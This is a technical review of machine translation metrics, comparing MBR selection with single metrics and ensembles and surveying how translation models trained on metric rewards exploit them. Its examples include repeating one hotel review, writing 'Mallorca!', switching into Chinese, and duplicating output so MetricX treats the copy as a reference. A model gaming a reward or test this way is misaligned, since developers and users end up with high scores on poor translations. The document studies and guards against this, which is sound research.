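| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE as a filter, then MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| "noNC" ensemble, mean rank | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
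| The same without lexical metrics | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Two-step ensemble without lexical metrics | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Choosing translations with MetricX more than halved their MetricX error score, but the raters found them no better than those from greedy decoding. No single metric significantly beat greedy decoding in any language pair, and several did significantly worse. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL did worse for Chinese to English, CometKiwi for English to German, and MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam. So did two regional versions of COMET, AfriCOMET-QE for Swahili and IndicCOMET for Malayalam.

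Choosing translations with MetricX reduced the penalty for "other" errors by 0.13 points but raised the penalty for accuracy errors by 0.18. The chosen translations read as well as before and had fewer style problems, but they were less faithful to the source. For Chinese to English, the accuracy penalty rose from 1.72 to 2.57.

The three ensembles at the bottom of the table all beat greedy decoding (p < 0.001). The mean-rank ensemble "noNC" reduced the total penalty by 0.25 points, or about one major error in every 20 segments. It reduced both accuracy errors and "other" errors, which neither MetricX nor MetricX-QE did on its own.

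The improvement from noNC was significant only in Swahili and Malayalam. For Chinese to English, where single metrics did the most harm, noNC scored 2.49 and greedy decoding 2.56, so the ensemble avoided most of the damage but added little. Kovacs and colleagues describe noNC as the best method in every pair except English to Hindi, but their figures also put other ensembles slightly ahead in German, Malayalam and Chinese to English. With differences this small, it makes more sense to treat the three ensembles as tied.

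### Why single metrics stopped helping

Earlier human evaluations had found that MBR decoding with a single learned metric did improve translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the translation models have changed since then. Older systems often produced clumsy text, so choosing candidates with a metric that favoured fluency could improve it a lot. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, and raters scored it above the human references in five of the six language pairs. The harm from the metric's errors therefore outweighed the improvements it could still bring.

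They considered two other explanations and rejected both. The losses could have come from speech transcripts and social media posts, which differ from most of the metrics' training data, but the ratings showed no clear effect of text type. They also might have picked poor metrics, so they compared the scores of untested metrics with the human ratings they had collected. Of the individual metrics, only XCOMET-XL looked somewhat better than those they had tested. The highest Kendall's tau for any single metric was about 0.34 for Chinese to English and 0.13 for English to German. This check is imperfect because metrics had already selected the rated translations, so they were not a random sample of the 128 candidates.

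The team also suggests that accuracy falls because MetricX, as used here, compares a candidate with the pseudo-references and never uses the source. If many samples contain the same fluent but invented content, a candidate that contains it too will match them and score well. This is plausible for MetricX, but it can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source and its choices had an even higher accuracy penalty (1.06). XCOMET-XXL uses both the source and the pseudo-references, and it raised the accuracy penalty for Chinese to English from 1.72 to 2.44.

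### An order that had not shipped

One sentence from the study shows how such an error gets through. A customer has phoned a shop to ask whether an order has shipped. The Chinese reply means roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Chinese can omit the verb after "not yet", but English usually needs something in its place. The previous sentence in the source text shows that the missing verb is "shipped".

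Greedy decoding kept the ambiguity with "The seller said not yet". Selecting with MetricX and selecting with XCOMET-XXL both gave a candidate that says the shop doesn't have the item in stock, which the source does not say. The table shows how several of the selected translations rendered "not yet", the rater's total penalty, and the scores from four metrics. Lower is better for the penalty, MetricX and MetricX-QE. The MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scores use the human reference.

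| Chosen by | Rendering of "not yet" | Penalty | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | not yet | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| MetricX, XCOMET-XXL | don't have it in stock yet | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| MetricX-QE | hadn't shipped it | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| CometKiwi | was not ready yet | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
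| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | is not yet ready | 5 | 0.432 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| noNC | not yet | 2 | 0.608 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The mistranslation got the best score in the table on both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, even though both compared it with a correct human reference. A developer who chose translations with one of these metrics and checked them with the other would have seen an improvement. XCOMET-XXL hardly distinguished the candidates, with scores only from 0.997 to 1.000. CometKiwi put the mistranslation clearly last, but MetricX-QE, which is also source-based, rated it only a little worse than the greedy translation.

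The noNC ensemble avoided the error and chose a sentence almost identical to the greedy one. The rater took off two points for fluency, probably because a comma joins the sentence's two halves without "and". Both source-based metrics did better on their own here, choosing translations with no errors. But a single sentence can only illustrate a mechanism, not show which method is better, and over the full test MetricX-QE did much worse than the ensemble.

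The example also shows how noisy the ratings are. One rater scored all the versions of a given segment. This keeps strict and lenient raters from distorting the comparison, but it also means no second rater can catch a mistake. Here the rater accepted "was not ready yet" but took off five points for "is not yet ready". Over 400 segments, one such mistake changes the average by about 0.01 points, so it matters little unless raters repeat it.

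### Reading both texts, or using more metrics

The study is good evidence for ensembles, but weaker evidence for combining the source with the reference. The name noNC means that the ensemble left out metrics whose licences forbid commercial use, namely the XCOMET and CometKiwi families. Nine of the study's general-purpose metrics remain:

- **Source-based:** MetricX-QE.
- **Source and reference:** COMET-22.
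- **Reference-based, neural:** MetricX, BLEURT and YiSi.
- **Reference-based, lexical:** sentence-level BLEU, chrF, chrF++ (chrF with word sequences added) and TER, which counts the edits that would turn the candidate into the reference.

These metrics differ in their inputs, in how they compare texts, and in who trained them and on what data. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. The source-based comparison also has little influence on the choice. If MetricX-QE ranks a candidate last of 128 (rank 127, counting from 0), that adds only about 14 to its mean rank over nine metrics, so a candidate ranked near the top by the other eight could still be chosen.

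The lexical metrics probably made little difference, since the ensemble scored 1.28 without them and 1.27 with them. Pairing MetricX-QE with MetricX comes closest to isolating the value of using both texts, because the metrics belong to one family and differ mainly in their input. MetricX-QE kept the best 32 of the 128 candidates, and MetricX chose among these by MBR decoding.

| Language pair | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX-QE | The pair | noNC |
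|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 1.89 |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.84 | 1.31 |

The metric pair did better than either metric alone in German, Hausa and Chinese to English, and scored between them in the other three language pairs. Its penalty over all six was 1.53, compared with 1.59 for MetricX and 1.77 for MetricX-QE, so the second comparison seems to have removed some of the harm. But it was no better than greedy decoding (1.52), and noNC did better than the metric pair in every language.

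Filtering is a different rule from mean rank, which could account for part of that gap. The study's other two-step method gives a closer comparison. It also kept 32 candidates, and for German and for Chinese to English it must have used the same filter, because MetricX-QE was the only general-purpose source-based metric without a commercial restriction. With that filter unchanged, using several reference-based metrics in the second step instead of MetricX alone reduced the penalty from 2.13 to 1.69 for German and from 2.81 to 2.55 for Chinese to English.

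This suggests that variety among the metrics helped more than using both the source and the reference. It fits the variance argument for independent errors, since MetricX and MetricX-QE have similar designs and probably make many of the same mistakes. Two metrics from unrelated families might have shown a larger benefit from using different texts. A direct test would have people rate the translations chosen by a varied ensemble of purely reference-based metrics, with and without source-based metrics added. Kovacs and colleagues did not include that comparison in their human evaluation.

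All the candidates also came from one translation model. A weaker model would make more errors that selecting with a metric could avoid, which could change the balance between the benefits and harms of selection.

### Reranking up to 1,024 samples

A year later, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) did find large gains from a single source-based metric, but with weaker models. The study used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 translations per source text and kept the one that CometKiwi-22 scored highest. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model on the 0-to-100 ESA scale.

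| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human references scored 73.5. Reranking helped every model, even though the sample was eight times as large as in the 2024 study and gave the metric far more chances to pick an overrated candidate.

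Two differences explain at least part of the contrast. First, Tan and colleagues used one random sample as their baseline. Random samples include bad ones that greedy decoding would usually avoid, so some of the gain may come just from not picking a bad sample. Second, their models were mostly weaker, and the gains were smallest for the two strongest models. This matches Kovacs and colleagues' suggestion that a single metric helps less as translation systems improve.

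The human ratings cover only the two ends of the range, one random sample and the best of 1,024. The learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 samples, but BLEU and chrF++ stopped rising at 16 to 32 samples and then fell slightly. Without ratings in between, it is unclear whether quality also peaked early. Some of the last increases in the learned metrics could be exploitation even if the best of 1,024 is far better than one random sample.

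Selection failed badly for English to Icelandic. Qwen2.5 writes poor Icelandic and sometimes switches into Chinese. In one example about prison oversight, the best of 64 candidates was Icelandic-looking nonsense with a CometKiwi score of 0.36. The best of 256 was partly Chinese and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. As the number of candidates grew, chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while MetricX, XCOMET and the other learned metrics kept rising, even though they all had an Icelandic reference.

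Adding another learned metric would probably not have prevented this, whether or not it used a reference. A lexical metric did detect the failure, so although noNC gave nearly identical results with and without its lexical metrics, that may not hold for languages the translation model handles badly. In MBR decoding, chrF would compare the Chinese candidate with the other samples. If most of those were in something like Icelandic, the candidate would share few characters with them and rank low. Tan and colleagues did not try this, and it would not have been enough in the prison example, because the candidates chosen from the smaller samples were also nonsense.

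### Cleaning one metric's scores

Ensembles take a lot of computation because each added reference-based metric has to score every pair of candidates again. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues tried to get some of the same protection from a single metric with SVD-MBR, the method in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (September 2026).

The scores that MBR decoding averages form a table $M$, with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference. Soetedjo and colleagues assume that real agreement among the translations produces a few broad patterns in this table, and that the metric's errors appear as scattered irregularities. They first standardise all the scores with one common mean and standard deviation, which does not change the winner. Singular value decomposition then splits the table into components, ordered by how much of the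 variation each explains, and the method keeps only the first $k$:

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad \hat{M} = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$$

With $k = 1$, each entry becomes a product of three numbers:

$$\hat{m}_{ij} = \sigma_1 u_i v_j$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the same for the whole table, $u_i$ depends on the candidate, and $v_j$ depends on the pseudo-reference, so the candidates' rows differ only in $u_i$. A candidate whose high average came from a few extreme scores against unusual pseudo-references tends to lose that advantage. The method then averages each row of the cleaned table as usual.

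The team tested this mainly on English-to-German translations from M2M100, a small translation model with 418 million parameters, using 256 candidates per sentence. Ordinary MBR decoding was prone to metric exploitation. In one example, chrF gave a higher score to a translation containing *postponieren*, a Germanised "postpone", than to one with the normal verb. The table shows the results with BLEURT as the utility and 256 pseudo-references.

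| Method | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without MBR decoding | 53.8 | 23.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| MBR decoding | 61.1 | 21.8 | 50.4 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| SVD-MBR, $k = 1$ | 60.1 | 22.3 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| SVD-MBR, $k = 2$ | 61.1 | 22.0 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| SVD-MBR, $k = 3$ | 61.1 | 21.9 | 50.5 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

With one component, SVD-MBR lost about 14% of the BLEURT gain and recovered about 41% of the BLEU loss. The other metrics rose by 0.2 points or less. The benefit shrank as the method kept more components, because the cleaned table became more like the original.

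With COMET as the utility and two components, SVD-MBR raised COMET's own score slightly, from 83.1 to 83.3, and raised most of the other metrics too. With BLEU as the utility, it lowered the average of the other metrics at every setting. The first component explains 76.5% of the variation in COMET's table but only 48.4% in BLEU's, so cutting down BLEU's table discards much more information. In one failure, the English source was a question about paying "any duties or customs". Ordinary MBR decoding with BLEU chose a translation with two different German words for the charges, but SVD-MBR chose one with *Zölle oder Zölle*, "customs or customs".

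Soetedjo and colleagues used no human ratings, arguing that automatic metrics are enough for their purpose of reducing the gap between the chosen metric and the rest. But Kovacs and colleagues had already found translations that several metrics scored higher than greedy decoding's output but people scored lower, so a gain of 0.2 points on the other metrics is weak evidence of better translation. The team also did not compare SVD-MBR directly with an ensemble.

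The method also has a limit that more data would not remove. It uses only one metric, and it discards irregular errors but keeps whatever most of the table has in common. If most samples had included the mistaken statement that the shop's item was out of stock, SVD-MBR would have kept the mistake as part of the main pattern.

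## Training translation systems on combined rewards

Selection methods can only choose among translations that a system has already sampled. Training changes what the system samples, so after thousands of updates it can produce outputs that once had almost no chance of appearing. A rare metric flaw that might cause a reranker to make only a few bad choices can therefore ruin a system trained on that metric.

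Yan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with translation systems that are small by today's standards. They trained each system in the ordinary way, then continued with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time and 12 candidate translations per source sentence. They then examined the version of each system that scored best on the metric it was trained on.

### The hotel review

For English to German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. The system had learned to translate many different English sentences into almost the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and its helpful staff. It produced one version of this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and another, which differs only in a capital letter, for 386. BLEURT scored the text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against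 "May the sunshine always be with you."

This required both the training data and the metric to favour the same kind of sentence. The German-English training data contained many hotel reviews, so the system could already produce such sentences easily. BLEURT also scored them highly whatever the reference, so every source sentence pushed the training in the same direction. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT scores such text leniently because its own training data came from similar corpora.

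For English to Chinese, BLEURT also rose sharply, by 29%, while BLEU fell by 97%. In the three directions into English, BLEURT rose by less than 2% and BLEU fell by only between 1% and 7%. An experiment limited to translation into English would therefore not have revealed the problem.

BARTScore failed more widely, probably because a metric based on a text-generating model's probabilities favours text that is easy to generate. After training on BARTScore, the German-to-English system often produced the word "Mallorca!" repeatedly. The team compared the candidate with the reference for translation into English, and with the source for translation out of English. BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six directions, including all three that used the source. Using the source instead of the reference made little difference, because the fault was in how BARTScore calculates its scores.

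### Repairing BLEURT with a second metric

Yan and colleagues then repeated the English-to-German training with BLEURT combined with either BERTScore or COMET. Both pairings prevented the collapse. BLEU stayed close to its starting level, and the learned metrics rose. With BLEURT and COMET together, COMET and both forms of UniTE rose by about 14.5%, compared with 10% to 13% for training on COMET alone.

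To check that the repeated sentences had gone, the team measured the entropy of the outputs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the test set that received output $i$. Training on BLEURT alone gave an entropy of 6.58, which is what a system would get by choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. Both combinations reached 11.55, the same as the human references.

That entropy figure is not evidence that the translations were good. The maximum for the test set is 11.55, the base-2 logarithm of 3,003, and a system reaches it whenever all its outputs are different, even if every one is a mistranslation. Yan and colleagues did no human evaluation, so the only evidence that the translations improved comes from other automatic metrics. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a second metric stopped the collapse than to the claim that it improved the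 translations.

The repair with BERTScore did not depend on the source either, because BERTScore and BLEURT both read only the candidate and the reference. BERTScore matches individual words, and a hotel review has few words to match in a reference about something else. A second repair worked without adding any metric. It mixed the metric-based loss with the ordinary word-by-word loss on the reference:

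$$L = \lambda L_{\text{metric}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{words}}$$

Results were best with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU stayed steady and the learned metrics rose, much as they had with the combined metrics. Keeping the system close to the reference seems to have mattered more than the method used to do so.

### UniTE with and without the source

In the same study, Yan and colleagues trained systems on UniTE with the reference alone and on UniTE with the source added, a comparison that the replacement tests on COMET and MetricX did not include. The table shows the relative change in BLEU.

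| Direction | Trained with the reference | Trained with source and reference |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | −31.7% | −39.1% |
| English to Chinese | −10.5% | −12.6% |
| English to Finnish | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| German to English | −16.6% | −9.6% |
| Chinese to English | −12.1% | −8.8% |
| Finnish to English | −10.5% | −6.3% |

Adding the source increased the loss in every direction out of English and reduced it in every direction into English. Both versions lost 16% on average, so adding the source did not by itself prevent drift.

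Harmless paraphrasing may account for some of the lost BLEU, but it explains the English to German results less convincingly. There, BLEU fell from 28.4 to 17.3 after training with the source and to 19.4 after training without it. COMET fell by 4% with the source and rose by 3% without it. UniTE did not collapse as BLEURT had, with or without the source, so it was the more robust metric.

### Adding word overlap to a learned metric

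Developers who train large language models with GRPO still face the same problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, trained open language models to reason before translating, with longer reasoning for harder sentences. In early trials with COMET or CometKiwi as the only quality metric, the reward stayed high while BLEU dropped rapidly. The model was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. The team responded by adding BLEU:

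$$r_q = \begin{cases} \text{BLEU}(h, r) + \text{COMET}(x, h, r) & \text{if the output has the right format} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both metrics range from 0 to 1. The full reward also adds 1 if the format is right or subtracts 1 if it is wrong, and deducts a penalty for repetitive reasoning.

GRPO uses only the differences in reward between translations in a group, so a metric's influence depends on how much its scores vary within that group. Suppose an accurate translation has a BLEU of 0.30 and a COMET of 0.85, and a vague paraphrase has 0.10 and 0.88. The paraphrase scores higher on COMET, but the accurate translation has the higher sum, 1.15 to 0.98, because the BLEU scores differ by 0.20 and the COMET scores by only 0.03. An excellent paraphrase with the same scores as the vague one would receive the same lower reward. A sum with equal weights can therefore behave like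 a reward made mostly of BLEU.

BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi rose together during training with the combined reward. Ye and colleagues average these three metrics to get their quality score, so two of the three metrics in the score are also in the reward. On the kinds of text used in training, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.62, ahead of two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 (66.23) and DeepSeek-R1 (65.40).

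Professional translators did not confirm this lead. Three compared the models' translations of 100 sentences between Chinese and English. They preferred DeepSeek-R1 to the trained model by 47% to 41% of comparisons, and DeepSeek-V3 by 40.5% to 27.5%. The combined reward may have raised the model's scores more than its quality, although the quality scores also cover German to English, so the two tests do not match exactly. The trained model beat TowerInstruct-13B, a translation model of similar size, by 54% to 30%. The translators did not compare it with a model trained on COMET alone, which would have directly tested the effect of adding BLEU.

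COMET reads the source but relies mainly on the reference. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PEGRL*, separate the two comparisons more cleanly. For English to Finnish and English to Turkish, their quality reward is the sum of a source-based metric and a reference-based one:

$$f(x, h, r) = \text{CometKiwi}(x, h) + \text{chrF++}(h, r)$$

The model translates the text, then edits its own translation. The edited text receives the combined reward, and the first draft receives the average reward of the edits made from it. Degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, receive −1. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model, before and after training, with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model, on English-to-Turkish text from WMT 2024.

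| Model | CometKiwi | chrF++ | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 59.3 | 44.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68.1 | 48.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1 | 56.2 | 77.8 |

All three scores rose, including XCOMET, which was not part of the reward. But the trained model matches DeepSeek-V3.2 only on CometKiwi, and trails it by eight points on chrF++ and four on XCOMET. Most likely, training really improved the model, but its CometKiwi scores now overstate its quality, even though the reward also included chrF++.

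### Rewards for text that nobody has translated

Liu and colleagues train on monolingual text because many languages have too few human translations to supply references. With the source-based form of MetricX-24 as the only reward, their models failed in several ways:

- **Wrong language.** An 8-billion-parameter model called LLaMAX3 wrote 92.4% of its translations in the wrong language, up from 7.7% before training.
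- **A reference of its own.** A much smaller model wrote every translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the candidate, so it treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched perfectly.
- **Invented additions.** One translation about safety in gymnastics added that athletes could concentrate on training without worrying about safety. MetricX gave it a penalty of only 2.05 out of 25.

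The second failure is peculiar to unified metrics, whose flexible input lets a system supply a false reference.

Liu and colleagues added two checks, both of which work without a reference:

$$R = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } h \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ -\text{MetricX}(x, h) + 20\, F_1(x, h') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A language identification program makes the first check. For the second, a multilingual language model finds pairs of words in the source and the candidate that have similar representations. Precision $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall $Q$ is the same number divided by the words in the source. The score combines them:

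$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

Suppose a source and its translation have ten words each, and nine of them pair up. Precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 0.9, which earns 18 points. Adding five invented words to the translation lowers precision to 0.6 and $F_1$ to 0.72, which earns 14.4. The additions would raise the total reward only if the MetricX part of it rose by more than 3.6 points. Leaving words out lowers recall in the same way.

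This check can itself be exploited by copying words from the source, because a copied word pairs perfectly with itself. The team therefore masks passages in another language before computing the score, which is why the formula uses $h'$ instead of $h$.

The next table shows what each part contributed for LLaMAX3. Its last two columns cover translation out of seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in every language into word pieces the same way. XCOMET uses both the source and the reference here, and the team gave translations in the wrong language the minimum XCOMET score.

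| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in word pieces | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human references average 62.0 word pieces, and only the full reward brought the model's output close to that length. With the language check alone, the model got the best XCOMET score in the table but a lower spBLEU than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added content. A developer who used XCOMET as the held-out metric would have chosen the wrong reward.

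The weight of 20 also had to be tuned. As the team raised it from 0 to 20, validation spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX and XCOMET scores got slightly worse. At 25, all three scores got worse, with spBLEU falling to 16.7. The team relied on spBLEU to choose the weight because they thought training might have inflated the learned metrics' scores. This tuning required reference translations, although the reward itself uses none.

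Human annotators compared translations from the fully trained model and the original LLaMAX3. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. This is good evidence that the complete method improves translation, but it does not show how much the alignment score contributed, since the annotators did not see translations from the model trained with the language check alone.

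Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, combine two source-based metrics with equal weights:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LaBSE}(x, h) + \text{CometKiwi}(x, h)\right)$$

LaBSE turns sentences in many languages into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the source and the candidate. The reward includes it to catch fluent translations that do not match the source. On 5,060 translations into four languages, the two metrics' scores correlated at 0.53, which the team takes as evidence that they complement each other. This is encouraging, but accurate metrics should agree to some extent because both follow the true quality, so the correlation does not show how often they make the same mistake.

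The team trained two sizes of NLLB-200, a translation model covering about 200 languages, on English sentences. Scores on chrF++ rose for all 13 target languages, and the largest gain was 5.0 points, for Traditional Chinese. The team reports no comparison with a system trained on LaBSE or CometKiwi alone, so it is unknown how much combining the rewards contributed to the gains.

A small human test supports only the largest gain. One annotator per language compared 50 pairs of translations from the smaller model, with one translation in each pair from before training and one from after.

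| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | Preferred trained | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.9 | 68% | 8% |
| Bengali | 2.0 | 20% | 31% |
| Turkish | 0.9 | 42% | 42% |
| Polish | 0.4 | 35% | 41% |

Only the result for Traditional Chinese is statistically significant. With 50 sentences and a single annotator, the test could easily have missed small improvements or losses in the other three.

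Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect exploitation in Yoruba, where the larger model gained 0.1 points on chrF++ but lost 0.006 on COMET-22. These changes are too small to settle the question. Training failed far more clearly on Tibetan. A short run raised the smaller model's chrF++ score by 3.0 points, but in a run of 10,000 steps the score eventually fell below 2.0.

The paper attributes this to how GRPO rescales rewards. Late in training, all the sampled translations received nearly the same reward, so the standard deviation of their rewards was close to zero. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which turns tiny differences in reward into large advantages. The training setup adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to prevent extreme values, but this helps only when the spread is even smaller. Rewards of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 still produce advantages of about +1.09, 0 and −1.09, almost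 the same as rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When the translations are about equally good, these small differences are mostly metric error, and training reinforces them almost as strongly as it would much larger differences.

CometKiwi, one half of the reward, was also least informative for Tibetan. Before training, the team had scored six versions of each of 50 sentences, ranging from a human translation to nonsense. The correlation between score and quality was 0.89 for LaBSE but only 0.12 for CometKiwi. The equal-weight average looked safe at 0.87, but the versions in this test differed widely in quality. In a group of similar translations, CometKiwi's noise could easily outweigh the differences LaBSE detects. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues recommend checking held-out text during training and stopping early.

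### Retraining the reward model

*RIVAL* updates the reward model as exploitation appears, whereas the rewards described so far stay fixed while the translation system changes. Its main task is translating informal Chinese video subtitles into English. The first reward model learned to rank GPT-4o's translations above those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and did so 99.5% of the time.

The reward model did not stay accurate once the weaker translation model began training on its reward. The reward kept rising, but when GPT-4o judged the translations against its own, they first came closer in quality and then fell further behind. The translation model had begun to add content with no basis in the source. The reward model had been trained on the translation model's original mistakes, which did not include these additions.

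*RIVAL* repeats the two stages of training in turn, which the paper writes as a contest:

$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(x, h_\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(x, h^{+})\right]$$

The translation system, with parameters $\theta$, produces the translation $h_\theta$, and a stronger translator produces $h^{+}$. Each round first updates $\theta$ to raise the reward of $h_\theta$, then updates the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to widen the reward gap between $h^{+}$ and $h_\theta$. Each new reward model also trains on some outputs from earlier rounds so that it still detects the old exploits.

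Retraining helped at first, raising GPT-4o's average mark for the subtitles from 3.13 before training to 3.68 after the second round, but the mark fell to 3.53 after the third. The CometKiwi score rose slightly in the third round, from 66.3 to 66.5, so it did not reflect the decline in GPT-4o's marks.

The team therefore added a second output to the reward model for its experiments on WMT text. This output learns to predict BLEU from the source and the candidate alone, although training it requires a stronger translation to compare the candidate with. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

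| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| Preference, three rounds | 30.1 | 71.9 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, three rounds | 39.4 | 72.6 |

Adding predicted BLEU as a second output raised BLEU by nine points without lowering CometKiwi. In English to German, a direction outside the training data, training with either reward lowered both metrics. Adding predicted BLEU made the drop in BLEU smaller there but the drop in CometKiwi larger.

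Another weakness of the subtitle results is that GPT-4o both wrote the stronger translations and graded the results, so a system could score well just by imitating GPT-4o's style. The team also compared GPT-4o's grades with human evaluation, which is a useful check, but general agreement would not rule out a preference for its own style.

### What each reward leaves unguarded

Only some of these designs compare the translation with both the source and a human reference. The others have no reference, so they combine different comparisons with the source. The two groups therefore leave different gaps. Most entries in the last column are inferences from how the metrics work, not failures that the teams observed.

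| Reward | What it reads besides the candidate | What it leaves unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT and BERTScore | reference | mistakes in the reference |
| BLEU and COMET | reference, and source through COMET | mistakes in the reference |
| CometKiwi and chrF++ | source and reference | candidates that CometKiwi overrates by more than chrF++ deducts |
| MetricX, alignment and language check | source | idioms translated word for word |
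| LaBSE and CometKiwi | source | text in the wrong language |
| *RIVAL* with predicted BLEU | source | mistakes and habits of the stronger translator |

In the earlier example, the source has "November" but the faulty reference has "August". BLEU rewards a system for writing "August", and COMET probably does too, so training on their sum would teach the system the mistake. If the reward instead combines CometKiwi and chrF++, CometKiwi favors "November" and chrF++ favors "August", so the outcome depends on which score changes more when that one word changes.

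Rewards without a reference avoid this mistake but have more trouble with idioms. The German sentence about the outbreak has six words, and all five words of *The outbreak came with announcement* match a German word, so that translation's alignment score is 0.91. In *The outbreak occurred predictably*, three of the four words have an obvious match, and the score is 0.60 if the alignment program finds none for "predictably". With a weight of 20, the literal translation gains a 6.2-point advantage, more than the 5 points MetricX would deduct if it counted the mistranslated idiom as a major error. The alignment score, which stops a system from adding or dropping words, could therefore also train it to translate idioms literally.

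## When different metrics share the same errors

Averaging several metrics helps only to the extent that their errors differ, as the variance formula for combined scores shows. Developers rarely measure whether they do. They tend to assume so when the metrics have different names or use different inputs, but metrics that look quite different can have much in common.

### Where shared errors come from

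Most learned metrics start from a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and they inherit some of its tendencies. Yan and colleagues trained translation systems on one metric at a time and tracked the scores from all the metrics. Scores from BERTScore and BLEURT, both built on the language model BERT, moved together, as did those from COMET and UniTE, both built on XLM-RoBERTa. For translation out of English, BERTScore and BLEURT still had a correlation of 0.82, even though BLEURT's tendency to overrate hotel reviews lowered it. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT corrected that tendency, so metrics with a common language model do not share every flaw. Yan and colleagues warn that their method finds flaws by comparing metrics, so it misses any flaw that all of them have.

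Reward models are the chatbot counterpart of learned metrics: networks trained to predict which answer a person would prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a model built on Gemma rated variants of "Love" highest and one built on Llama rated variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Translation metrics built on the same language model could likewise share a bias that was absent from the human ratings used to train them.

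Metrics can also share errors that come from the human ratings they train on, which for most learned metrics are scores from past WMT competitions. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes three "sentinel" metrics trained on such scores, one reading only the source, one only the reference and one only the candidate translation. The source-only and reference-only metrics ranked 25th on three of four measures of agreement with human scores, as expected, since they ignore the translation. The candidate-only metric ranked 6th, 10th, 11th and 16th on the four measures. Some of that success is legitimate, since a reader can judge fluency from the candidate alone. But any metric trained on these ratings can learn the same shortcuts, whether it also receives a source, a reference or both.

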